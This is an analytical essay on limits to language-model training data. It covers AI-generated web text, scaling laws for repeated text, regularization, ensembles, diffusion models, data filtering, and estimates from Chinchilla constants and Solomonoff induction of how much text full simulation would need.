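Blocking crawlers hasn't removed much text from the total so far. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated that over 20% of the older tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, came from pages now closed to Common Crawl. If 20% of the whole stock were lost, developers would run out of text only about three months sooner, assuming the amount they use for training grows 2.4-fold a year. Developers also still have the copies they made earlier, and some publishers sell access. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking others.

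The effect on the quality of new text is less clear. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of tokens from news outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% in FineWeb, the larger collection that FineWeb-Edu comes from. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in educational quality. The share of FineWeb that scored high enough to be included in FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and has averaged 9.7% since.

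### Pages written by machines

Language models now write a lot of the new text on the web. For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on English pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. Pew cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these may not be typical of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably account for a small part of the total.

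A larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives a much higher estimate. It analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

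Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is more common on English pages than on others, so Pew's restriction to English can't explain its lower figure. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and tried to correct for false alarms and missed AI text, using labelled examples and pages from before 2022. They also weighted their results to represent all Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters of text. The effect of each difference is unclear, so the true share could reasonably be anywhere from a tenth to a quarter.

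AI text has increased mostly on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected group. The two least connected groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase since 2021. Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites, compared with around 10% on .com sites.

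These are shares of pages, and the shares of tokens may differ. They also describe only what is online now. Machine-written pages mainly make new human text harder to find, and don't reduce the amount that developers have already collected. If the indexed web grows by 10% a year, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered, it gains about 50 trillion raw tokens annually, of which perhaps 10 trillion are usable. If models write a third of the new text, less than 7 trillion of those usable tokens come from humans.

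OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any of the training datasets in the table above, though only some of this text ends up on public pages.

Developers therefore have to filter out machine-written pages or train on them, and training on them can make models worse over time. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated pages from V4's web data for this reason. No filter is perfect, because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human writing, and many pages are human drafts that a model has edited. Text collected before late 2022 contains almost no AI writing, but developers can get more text from before then only by digitising older writing or gaining access to private collections.

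## How far a fixed stock of text can be stretched

Computing power for training is growing much faster than the supply of human writing, so developers will increasingly have more computing power than they can use on new text. They can use the surplus to train on the same text repeatedly, to train larger models or more of them, or to change the training task. In small experiments, these methods worked as well as ordinary training on several times as much text. But the experiments were thousands of times smaller than the training of a leading model, and there are signs that the gain shrinks as the amount of text grows.

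### Going over the same text again

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, first released in 2023, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how useful repeated text is for training. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on a cleaned collection of web pages. In some runs they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model's size and the number of epochs. In others they fixed the model and the total number of tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique.

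The best-known result comes from the second kind of run. A model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass through 178 billion tokens. With 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training.

To turn such results into a formula, the researchers assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the text is worth about as much as

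D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

fresh tokens, and D′ takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R\* sets how fast repetition loses its value, and the best fit was about 15.4. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.6, and 40 epochs are worth 15.2. By the fortieth epoch, another pass adds less than a tenth of what fresh text would. However long training continues, the total can't exceed 1 + R\*, or 16.4 passes.

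The runs with a fixed amount of text showed that a model can learn much more from the text than it does in a single epoch. For 100 million tokens, following the Chinchilla results means training a model with about 7 million parameters for one epoch, which gave a loss of 8.10 nats. The best model had 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs and reached a loss of 3.72, but it needed more than a thousand times as much computing power.

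### When repetition does harm

In this formula, repeating text can stop helping, but it can't make a model worse. Real models do get worse with enough repetition because they overfit. They memorise sentences from the training text, so their loss on that text keeps falling while their loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit, on the grounds that a developer can stop training earlier.

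Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept those runs in. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

Repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the data term, but the last term adds a penalty for overfitting. This penalty grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. Even this version, which adds only the constant P, fitted Muennighoff's published runs better than the older formula.

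The two laws recommend different model sizes and numbers of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters as computing power grows. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two laws using 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget. They trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven epochs under the older law, and one with 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs under their own. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower.

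The new law also suggests that repetition helps less at larger scales. If a developer uses ten times as much text and a model ten times as large, N/U stays the same, and so does the penalty for each extra epoch. But the data term is smaller, so there is less to gain from that epoch.

For the same text, the best number of epochs also depends on the model's size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with general web pages, which made up a fifth of the training tokens. When the specialised text was mathematical, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 epochs of it than with 8. For a model with 520 million parameters, 8 epochs were better by about half a nat and took half as much training. A developer who tunes repetition on a small model and copies the setting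 to a large one could therefore make the large model's predictions much worse.

### Stronger regularization and ensembles

Overfitting depends on the training method as well as the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed text and unlimited computing power. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, adjusting the model's size and the number of epochs brought the loss down to 3.75 nats at best, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

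Their first improvement was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularization, which means any method that discourages memorising. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps enlarging it. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but the best values here were between 0.8 and 3.2. With this change, larger models always predicted better, up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times the size that the Chinchilla results recommend for so little text. The fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 nats.

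The second improvement was to train several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different document order, and average their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 nats as both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

They then estimated how much unique text the standard method would need to match each limit. It would need 2.29 times as much to match the limit with strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the limit with ensembles. Both limits are extrapolations. Among the models they actually trained, the best single model matched the standard method with 2.09 times as much text, and the best ensemble of five matched it with 3.75 times as much. The standard method already included repetition, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

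Large factors like these can come from fairly modest reductions in loss. If two methods trained on D tokens of text have losses of A₁/D^α + E and A₂/D^α + E, the first needs (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) times as much text to match the second. Kim and colleagues found α to be about 0.235, so reducing the part of the loss above E by a third has the same effect as using about five times as much text. For the same reason, a small error in the estimated loss becomes a large error in the factor. When they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, α and E were similar for all the methods, which suggests that the factor would stay constant as the text grew, although four amounts of text spanning a factor of eight are weak evidence for this.

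Using an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every model in it has to run. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model, the same size as each of the eight, on a mixture of that text and the original. This procedure, called distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The data processing inequality implies that the gain came from better use of the original text.

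Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens using an earlier study's settings. About half of the ensemble's improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from repeating the text and using smaller batches. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't have these advantages, so the comparison favors the ensemble.

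Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay helps. Raising it to 1.0 reduced their overfitting coefficient, P, by about 70%.

### Filling in blanks

A more radical approach changes what the model has to predict. A diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks, and it writes by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several steps. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. The hidden tokens differ from one epoch to the next, so the model almost never gets the same prediction task twice.

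Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. The diffusion models were much worse after one epoch. But with 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. In Muennighoff's formula, R\* was about 500 for the diffusion models and 31 for the ordinary ones.

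Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 0.5 to 96 billion unique tokens. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters did about as well on 0.5 billion tokens as an ordinary model did on 1.5 billion, and they put the gain at more than threefold. They also trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and it overtook an ordinary model with matched settings on coding tests.

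Most of the diffusion models' advantage probably comes from weak regularization in the ordinary models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model's loss fell to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. The 3.48 is only an upper bound on the diffusion model's loss, so the two models performed about equally well.

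There is less agreement about whether hiding tokens itself helps. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid tokens from ordinary models and saw no benefit, though training them to predict tokens in 16 different orders helped a lot. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion models' advantage to the hidden tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with enough regularization of other kinds. The results may differ because the studies used different settings. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models with strong weight decay and added the task of predicting the next token in a copy of the text with some tokens hidden. Adding this task lowered the loss for every model they tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They estimated that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

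Diffusion also takes a lot of computing power on large collections of text. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the computing power a diffusion model needs to overtake an ordinary one grows roughly as U^2.17, where U is the number of tokens in the collection. Extrapolated to 30 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 4 × 10³¹ operations, some 80,000 times more than today's largest training runs use. Diffusion looks more useful for small collections, such as everything written in a rare language.

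### Whether the gains survive with more text

R\* needn't be the same for every model and every amount of text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let it vary with both. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, adjusted weight decay as well as the learning rate, and added up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or rephrased text. For repetition, the best fit was

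R\* = e^10.93 × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41),

where D is the number of fresh tokens. Because the two exponents are almost equal, N nearly cancels out, leaving roughly D^(−0.42). So the most that repetition can add depends almost entirely on how much text there is. R\* is about 30 for 100 million tokens and 2.7 for 30 billion, and it falls by a factor of 2.6 each time the text grows tenfold.

One explanation is that after training on a huge amount of text, the examples a model still lacks are mostly of rare patterns, and repeating the same text doesn't add any.

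Qin and colleagues conclude that the common advice to train for about four epochs suits only medium-sized models, with around 3 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of text, and that larger models should be trained for fewer. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock of human text assumes that repetition roughly triples the value of about 100 trillion usable tokens. If the formula holds at that scale, repetition would add only about 10% to their value.

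That is a very long extrapolation, and there are reasons to think it is too pessimistic. When the researchers fitted the law only to their two smallest models and predicted the losses of larger ones, the typical error was about 8%. That is reasonable across a 20-fold range of sizes, but many of the effects at issue are smaller than that. For the 8.7 billion parameters and 44 billion tokens of Muennighoff's largest experiment, the new formula implies that four epochs should raise the loss by about 2% compared with fresh text, about four times the increase that Muennighoff and colleagues measured. The two studies used different text and training settings, so this comparison is rough. The decline in R\* still seems real, because a law with a constant R\* fitted Qin's runs considerably worse, but it may be slower than the formula suggests.

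### Some tokens are worth more than others

The calculations so far treat every fresh token as equally valuable, but Patel and Han (2026) found large differences in value in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

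At the largest computing budget, better training text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025. Better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

The text in 2019 was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 it was Ultra-FineWeb, made up of pages selected from crawls of the whole web by a program trained to recognise those that improve models. The advantage came from better selection rather than more text, because this budget needs only about 6 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, and OpenWebText had more than that.

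Under the Chinchilla rule, computing power grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the 12-fold saving in computing power corresponds roughly to using √12, or about 3.5, times fewer tokens. For a small model and these tests, a token from 2025 was therefore worth about 3.5 tokens from 2019. Forecasts that compare the stock of tokens with the demand for them leave out this change in the value of a token, so they could be wrong by a similar factor even if their counts are right.

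Better selection doesn't necessarily make the stock larger, though. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of the text and makes each remaining token worth 3.5 times as much. The filtered text is then worth only 35% as much as the original to a developer with enough computing power to train on all of the original. Filtering mainly saves computing power, which matters less to a developer who has plenty of it and is short of text.

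Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the unfiltered sample for enough epochs. Large models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, probably because the pages still showed which words tend to occur together.

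Patel and Han acknowledge that some of the advantage they measured from selecting text may therefore disappear in larger models. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that training only on the highest-rated text made models worse beyond about 10²¹ operations, once the models had used up that text, while adding lower-rated text labeled by quality kept helping.

Mohri and colleagues estimated that 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl would become better training data than a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, which is still out of reach. They put today's largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. In the meantime, developers can add code to their training text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their web text with Python code without lowering scores on language tasks, so code can double the supply where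 there is enough of it.

### What 30 trillion tokens could be worth

A large model in 2026 is typically trained on about 30 trillion tokens of text. All the estimates of how far that much text would stretch rely on much smaller experiments. Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter runs used about 50,000 times less computing power than today's largest runs, and Patel and Han's used 50 million times less. Qin's study used at most 30 billion tokens of unique text, a thousand times less than 30 trillion, and Kim's main experiments used at most 1.6 billion, nearly 20,000 times less.

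Every figure in the table is an extrapolation of the formulas to 30 trillion tokens. For Qin's formula, the table uses a model with a trillion parameters.

| Method | Basis | Worth in fresh tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | Muennighoff and colleagues | 112 |
| Unlimited epochs | Muennighoff and colleagues | 492 |
| Unlimited epochs | Qin and colleagues | 35 |
| Ensemble of five, high estimate | Kim and colleagues, with four epochs valued as in the first row | 420 |
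| Ensemble of five, low estimate | Kim and colleagues, with repetition valued as in the third row | 60 |

The high estimate for ensembles multiplies 30 trillion by 3.75, the gain Kim and colleagues got from training five models, and then by 3.7 for four epochs. The low estimate replaces 3.75 with about 1.8, the part of the gain that ensembles added to strong weight decay, because Qin's models already had well-chosen weight decay.

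The results from Qin's formula are very sensitive to its constants. If the exponent on N rose from −0.41 to −0.35, the edge of its confidence interval, and the other constants stayed the same, the 35 trillion would become 55 trillion.

Some of these options also take too much compute for now. Each model in Kim and colleagues' best ensemble had seven parameters per unique token. At that ratio, an ensemble for 30 trillion tokens would have five models with 210 trillion parameters each. Training them for about 16 epochs would take roughly 3 × 10³⁰ operations, about 6,000 times as many as today's largest runs. Smaller ensembles would take less compute, but nobody has measured how much they would improve prediction with so much text.

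Training a single trillion-parameter model for four epochs on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is close to what the largest developers already use. Those tokens would then be as useful as 35 trillion fresh ones by Qin's formula or 112 trillion by Muennighoff's, depending on which is more accurate at that scale.

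## How much text a full simulation would need

Repetition and ensembles might make 30 trillion tokens as useful as anywhere from 35 trillion to several hundred trillion fresh ones. Nobody has measured how much text full simulation needs, so we don't know whether that would bring models close to it. Scaling laws, the statistics of language and Solomonoff's theorem each allow a rough estimate of the amount needed. About three times the effective stock of human text might be enough by a lenient standard, but the scaling laws imply that a strict one would require hundreds of millions of times that stock. These calculations apply published constants to amounts of text far beyond any experiment, so they illustrate what the theories imply and aren't forecasts.

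### What the scaling laws imply

In the Chinchilla law, the data term B/D^β is the extra loss that would remain if a model had unlimited parameters but only D tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated B at 410.7 and β at about 0.285. Epoch AI refitted the law to 240 of the original runs, which it reconstructed from a published chart, and got 2,085 and 0.366. The data term then comes to:

| Training tokens | Original constants, nats per token | Refitted constants, nats per token |
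|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| 300 trillion | 0.031 | 0.011 |

The original paper rounds β to 0.28. Using that value would raise the figures in the middle column to about 0.07 and 0.04. All of these figures depend on the formula still holding at 60 to 600 times the largest amount of text in the original runs. They also depend on counting the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens as fresh text, although much of it is repeated text.

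At 30 trillion tokens, the data term is only 1.3% to 3.4% of the predicted loss, so models might seem to be almost at the limit. But a full simulation has to get rare inferences right, and these hardly affect the average. In the detective novel, an average excess of 0.01 bits per token left room for about 700 misses like the culprit's name. The formula can be turned around to give the amount of text that a stricter standard would take:

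| Excess loss allowed, bits per token | Missed inferences per novel | Text needed, refitted constants | Text needed, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | 3 times the effective stock | 190 times |
| 0.001 | 70 | 1,700 times | 610,000 times |
| 0.000014 | 1 | 190 million times | 1.8 trillion times |

The requirements grow quickly because the exponents are small. Each tenfold cut in the data term takes about 540 times as much text with the refitted constants and 3,200 times as much with the original ones. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent for this kind of training cannot in theory exceed 1/2, and even at that limit a tenfold cut would take 100 times as much text. The last row is the least reliable because it extends the curve by at least eleven orders of magnitude.

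### What the fitted floor may hide

The second table includes only the loss above the constant E. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", but a fit can only identify the part of the loss that stayed the same in all its runs. Suppose some kind of reasoning would lower the loss by 0.1 nats, but no model can learn it from fewer than 10 trillion tokens. None of the Chinchilla runs had that much text, so the fit would have included the whole 0.1 nats in E.

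The estimates of E also differ by more than the loss that additional text could remove. Epoch AI's value of 1.82 nats is 0.12 nats above the original estimate, and its standard error of 0.03 nats is larger than the refitted data term at 30 trillion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the Chinchilla advice about balancing model size and text, but that advice depends on how quickly the loss falls, not on E.

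A newer extrapolation leaves more room for improvement. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for models with 512 bytes of context. The best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, which is about 0.18 bits per token above the floor at four bytes per token. The Chinchilla law would put a trillion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens only 0.08 to 0.14 bits per token above the floor. The amount of training text alone doesn't determine how close a model gets to the floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682 in the same test, despite being trained on 33 trillion tokens.

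A loss floor estimated for 512 bytes of context doesn't apply when a model has a whole book as context. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested four open models on 500 long books and 500 long scientific documents, using up to 131,008 tokens of each. Every doubling of the context lowered the loss, with no sign of a plateau. Each gain was roughly 77% to 83% as large as the one before. If that ratio held indefinitely, unlimited context would lower the loss by a further three to five times the gain from the last doubling.

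When the researchers shuffled passages of the earlier text, long contexts helped the models less, even though every passage was still there, so the models were using the order of the passages and not just an author's vocabulary.

The lowest achievable loss with unlimited context could be zero. In 1990, Hilberg reanalysed Shannon's guessing experiment and argued that uncertainty about the next letter might keep falling towards zero as the known text grows. Scheibner and colleagues found their measurements compatible with this, but the loss fell much more slowly than short contexts would suggest. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the irreducible loss into a part that extra context could remove and a "subjective" part that it couldn't. Making the model larger or training it on more text reduces neither part.

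Average loss also doesn't show where the remaining errors are. With the refitted constants, the data term at 30 trillion tokens is about 0.035 bits per token. If all of it fell on the hardest 1% of tokens, the excess on each would be 3.5 bits. On those tokens, the model would typically give the right token less than a tenth of the probability it should, even if it predicted the other 99% as well as possible.

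### Predicting the exponent from language itself

The Chinchilla constants describe how quickly the loss falls but don't explain why. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent from two measurable properties of text. Their argument is about how far back a model can usefully look:

1. Tokens that are n places apart are less strongly correlated the larger n is. The correlation falls roughly as n^(−b). (The paper writes β for b, but it isn't the β of the Chinchilla law.)
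2. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect real ones only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2b)), which is its horizon.
3. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens the model can use.
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, most of its excess loss comes from the text beyond it. Putting the horizon in place of n gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2b)).

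The exponent for training text is therefore γ/(2b). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and b was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, γ was 0.265 and b was 0.94, which gives 0.141. They then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. They also checked the assumption in step 4 for distances of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, and it held.

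These exponents are about half the size of those in the Chinchilla law, but the comparison isn't fair. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ to the loss itself without first subtracting a floor, which makes a curve that levels off look shallower. Taken at face value, the exponents would mean that a tenfold cut in excess loss takes between 250,000 and 12 million times as much text.

The loss also cannot keep falling at that rate without a floor. Under Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla law, a very large model's loss falls by 20% as the training text grows from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. With an exponent of 0.141 and no floor, it would fall by 48%. The theory therefore needs a floor, or a different exponent, for larger collections of text.

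### How much text distant clues would take

The horizon matters more for full simulation than the exponent. To predict the culprit on the last page, a model has to use clues from tens of thousands of tokens earlier. In the theory, a horizon ten times as long requires 58 to 76 times as much text. Suppose 100 million tokens of training text give a horizon of 30 tokens, roughly the scale of these experiments. A horizon of 100,000 tokens, the length of the novel, would then require 160 trillion to 420 trillion tokens of text, about as much as the entire effective stock.

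Real models already seem to do better than this calculation predicts. For the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, it gives a horizon of 17,000 to 26,000 tokens. But Lufkin and colleagues included two Llama 3.1 models in their tests and found no distance at which more context stopped helping.

Correlations may fade more slowly over long distances than over the few dozen tokens in the experiments. In web text, Scheibner and colleagues found that the information one character gives about another falls only as the distance between them to the power −0.12, out to thousands of characters. The picture of a growing horizon still fits their results, because their 1.7-billion-parameter model soon reached nearly its final loss for short contexts but improved much more slowly at using long ones.

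However, detecting that two chapters are related is easier than working out what a clue in one implies about the other. The theory is based on correlations between pairs of tokens, while the culprit's name may depend on a dozen clues that are uninformative on their own. The amount of text needed could therefore be much higher than the horizon suggests. It could also be lower for a better learner. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks, another kind of neural network, can learn from less data than Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts. The researchers suggest that undiscovered methods might similarly outperform transformers on real text.

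### A source that fits in 375 gigabytes

Solomonoff's theorem limits an ideal learner's total excess loss to K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program for the source of the text. An average excess of 0.01 bits per token over 300 trillion tokens adds up to 3 trillion bits. So if a program shorter than 3 trillion bits (375 gigabytes) can describe whatever produces human writing, the learner's average excess over those tokens must be below 0.01 bits per token.

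Reading the same text twice doesn't help an ideal learner, so it is fairer to count only the 100 trillion distinct tokens. The limit on the program's size is then 125 gigabytes. To guarantee at most one missed inference per novel, even with 300 trillion tokens, the program would have to fit in about 540 megabytes.

It isn't obvious whether 375 gigabytes could describe a society of writers. That is enough to store a neural network with about 190 billion 16-bit parameters. Divided among five billion internet users, it comes to 600 bits per person. At Shannon's rates, this is about a short paragraph of English, with nothing left over for what people have in common. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so recording one bit per synapse for a single person would take 33 times the 375-gigabyte limit.

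But the program only has to give the right probabilities for text, so it doesn't have to list people or their synapses. It could describe how languages, bodies and institutions work in general, treat each writer's birthplace and opinions as random draws, and infer them from the text as it comes in. This program would be much shorter, but its loss would be higher because it would have to infer facts that a longer program already contained.

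The theorem applies to both programs because it holds for every computable source. So the excess loss depends partly on what we count as irreducible. An extreme program might contain only the laws of physics, if these are computable, and leave all of history to chance. It could be very short, but no real computer could use it to predict the text of a newspaper.

Lufkin and colleagues estimated how much a stretch of text reveals about the next stretch of equal length, and found that the amount grows roughly as the 0.6 power of the length. William Bialek and coauthors had earlier argued that no source with a finite number of parameters can produce such growth, so the measurements might seem to rule out any finite description.

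The program can still be finite. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) links such growth to the number of facts that a reader can infer from a text, and gives examples of simple random processes that show it. A short program can keep generating random facts and repeating them later, so a longer text always reveals more of them. The measurements are therefore consistent with a source that has a short program and an unlimited number of facts to learn.

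No one seems to have published an estimate of K(μ) for human writing. If it were above about 800 trillion bits, the theorem would allow an average excess larger than the entire loss of today's models, so it would guarantee nothing. Prediction might still go well, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on the excess.

This guarantee doesn't apply to real training, even if the program is short. The proof depends on including every program from the start, while a transformer represents only the patterns that its size allows and its training finds. It can give almost no probability to a text that a short program predicts easily, and training on more text may not correct this if the model never learns the pattern.

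### Training on the output of random programs

Some researchers have tried to bring networks closer to universal prediction by training them on the output of random programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains why this could work. If a computer runs random bits as a program, the chance of running a particular program p, which is |p| bits long, is 2^(−|p|). This is also the program's weight in Solomonoff's prior. The outputs then follow that prior, and a network that predicted them as well as possible would be carrying out Solomonoff induction.

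In practice, the researchers had to limit the programs, so they used a language with seven instructions, ran each program for 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them had a lower loss than a reference calculated from the programs, which the researchers describe as a loose reference. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on a simpler class of sources for which the best predictor is known, and the largest transformers matched that predictor.

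Training on random programs helped the networks only a little on other tasks. Transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but they did poorly on sequences longer than the ones they had trained on.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used random neural networks in place of random programs. Bloem passed random characters through a network with random weights, passed some of the results through further random networks, and trained transformers on the output. Without having seen any human writing, these transformers did better than blind guessing, which requires 8 bits per character, on six test sources that included natural language and computer code. On some sources they also beat a simple model that predicts each character from at most five preceding ones. Larger transformers did better,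 and this pre-training helped them learn faster and generalise better when Bloem later trained them on real data.

Bloem describes the method as trading computation for data. This trade is limited because random computations contain no information about people or events. Training on them might help a network learn general ways of finding patterns, so that it needs less human text to learn a given structure, but it would still need human text to learn which patterns people produce. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a randomly sampled program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but is extremely unlikely to do so.

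### A good average and a bad worst case

A network trained this way will only approximate the ideal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds. Let η be the network's total excess loss in bits over the ideal predictor, averaged over all sources by weight. The approximation adds at most about η to the average prediction error. But for a single source μ, it can add an error on the order of η × 2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that this happens for infinitely many sources.

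Their proof uses rare openings. Suppose one text in a million begins with a certain phrase and continues with 10,000 binary digits that follow a simple rule. A network predicts every other text perfectly but guesses these digits at random. Its excess loss is 10,000 bits on one text in a million, or an average of 0.01 bits per text. Someone who looked only at the average would hardly notice that the network hasn't learned the rule.

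Random programs are extremely unlikely to produce human writing, so predicting their output well on average guarantees very little about predicting human writing. With K(μ) in the trillions, the worst-case limit is too large to be useful. The choice of programming language also matters more for the approximation than for the ideal predictor. If switching languages changes the length of programs by up to c bits, the ideal predictor's limit rises by an amount proportional to c, but the approximation error can grow by a factor of 4^c.

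Ordinary training has a similar weakness. The mix of training text takes the place of Solomonoff's weights, and a model can have a low average loss while predicting rare kinds of text badly. Li and Teng show that developers can prevent this for an important kind of text by giving it a fixed share λ of the training data. The upper bound on the approximation error for that kind of text is then proportional to η/λ, however rare that text was before.

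### When computing power is the obstacle

Some predictions take very little text to learn but far too much computation to make. A short program can generate pages that each give a 600-digit number followed by its two 300-digit prime factors. If the program is 5,000 bits long, the universal predictor's total expected excess loss on these pages is at most 5,000 bits, however many pages there are. A model that can't factor the numbers loses several hundred bits on every page.

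If factoring is as hard as cryptographers think, more examples wouldn't help such a model. There are over 10^296 primes with 300 digits, so two pages would practically never share one by chance, and the factors on one page don't help predict those on the next. Even if developers filled all 300 trillion tokens with these pages, the model's predictions of the factors would still be guesses.

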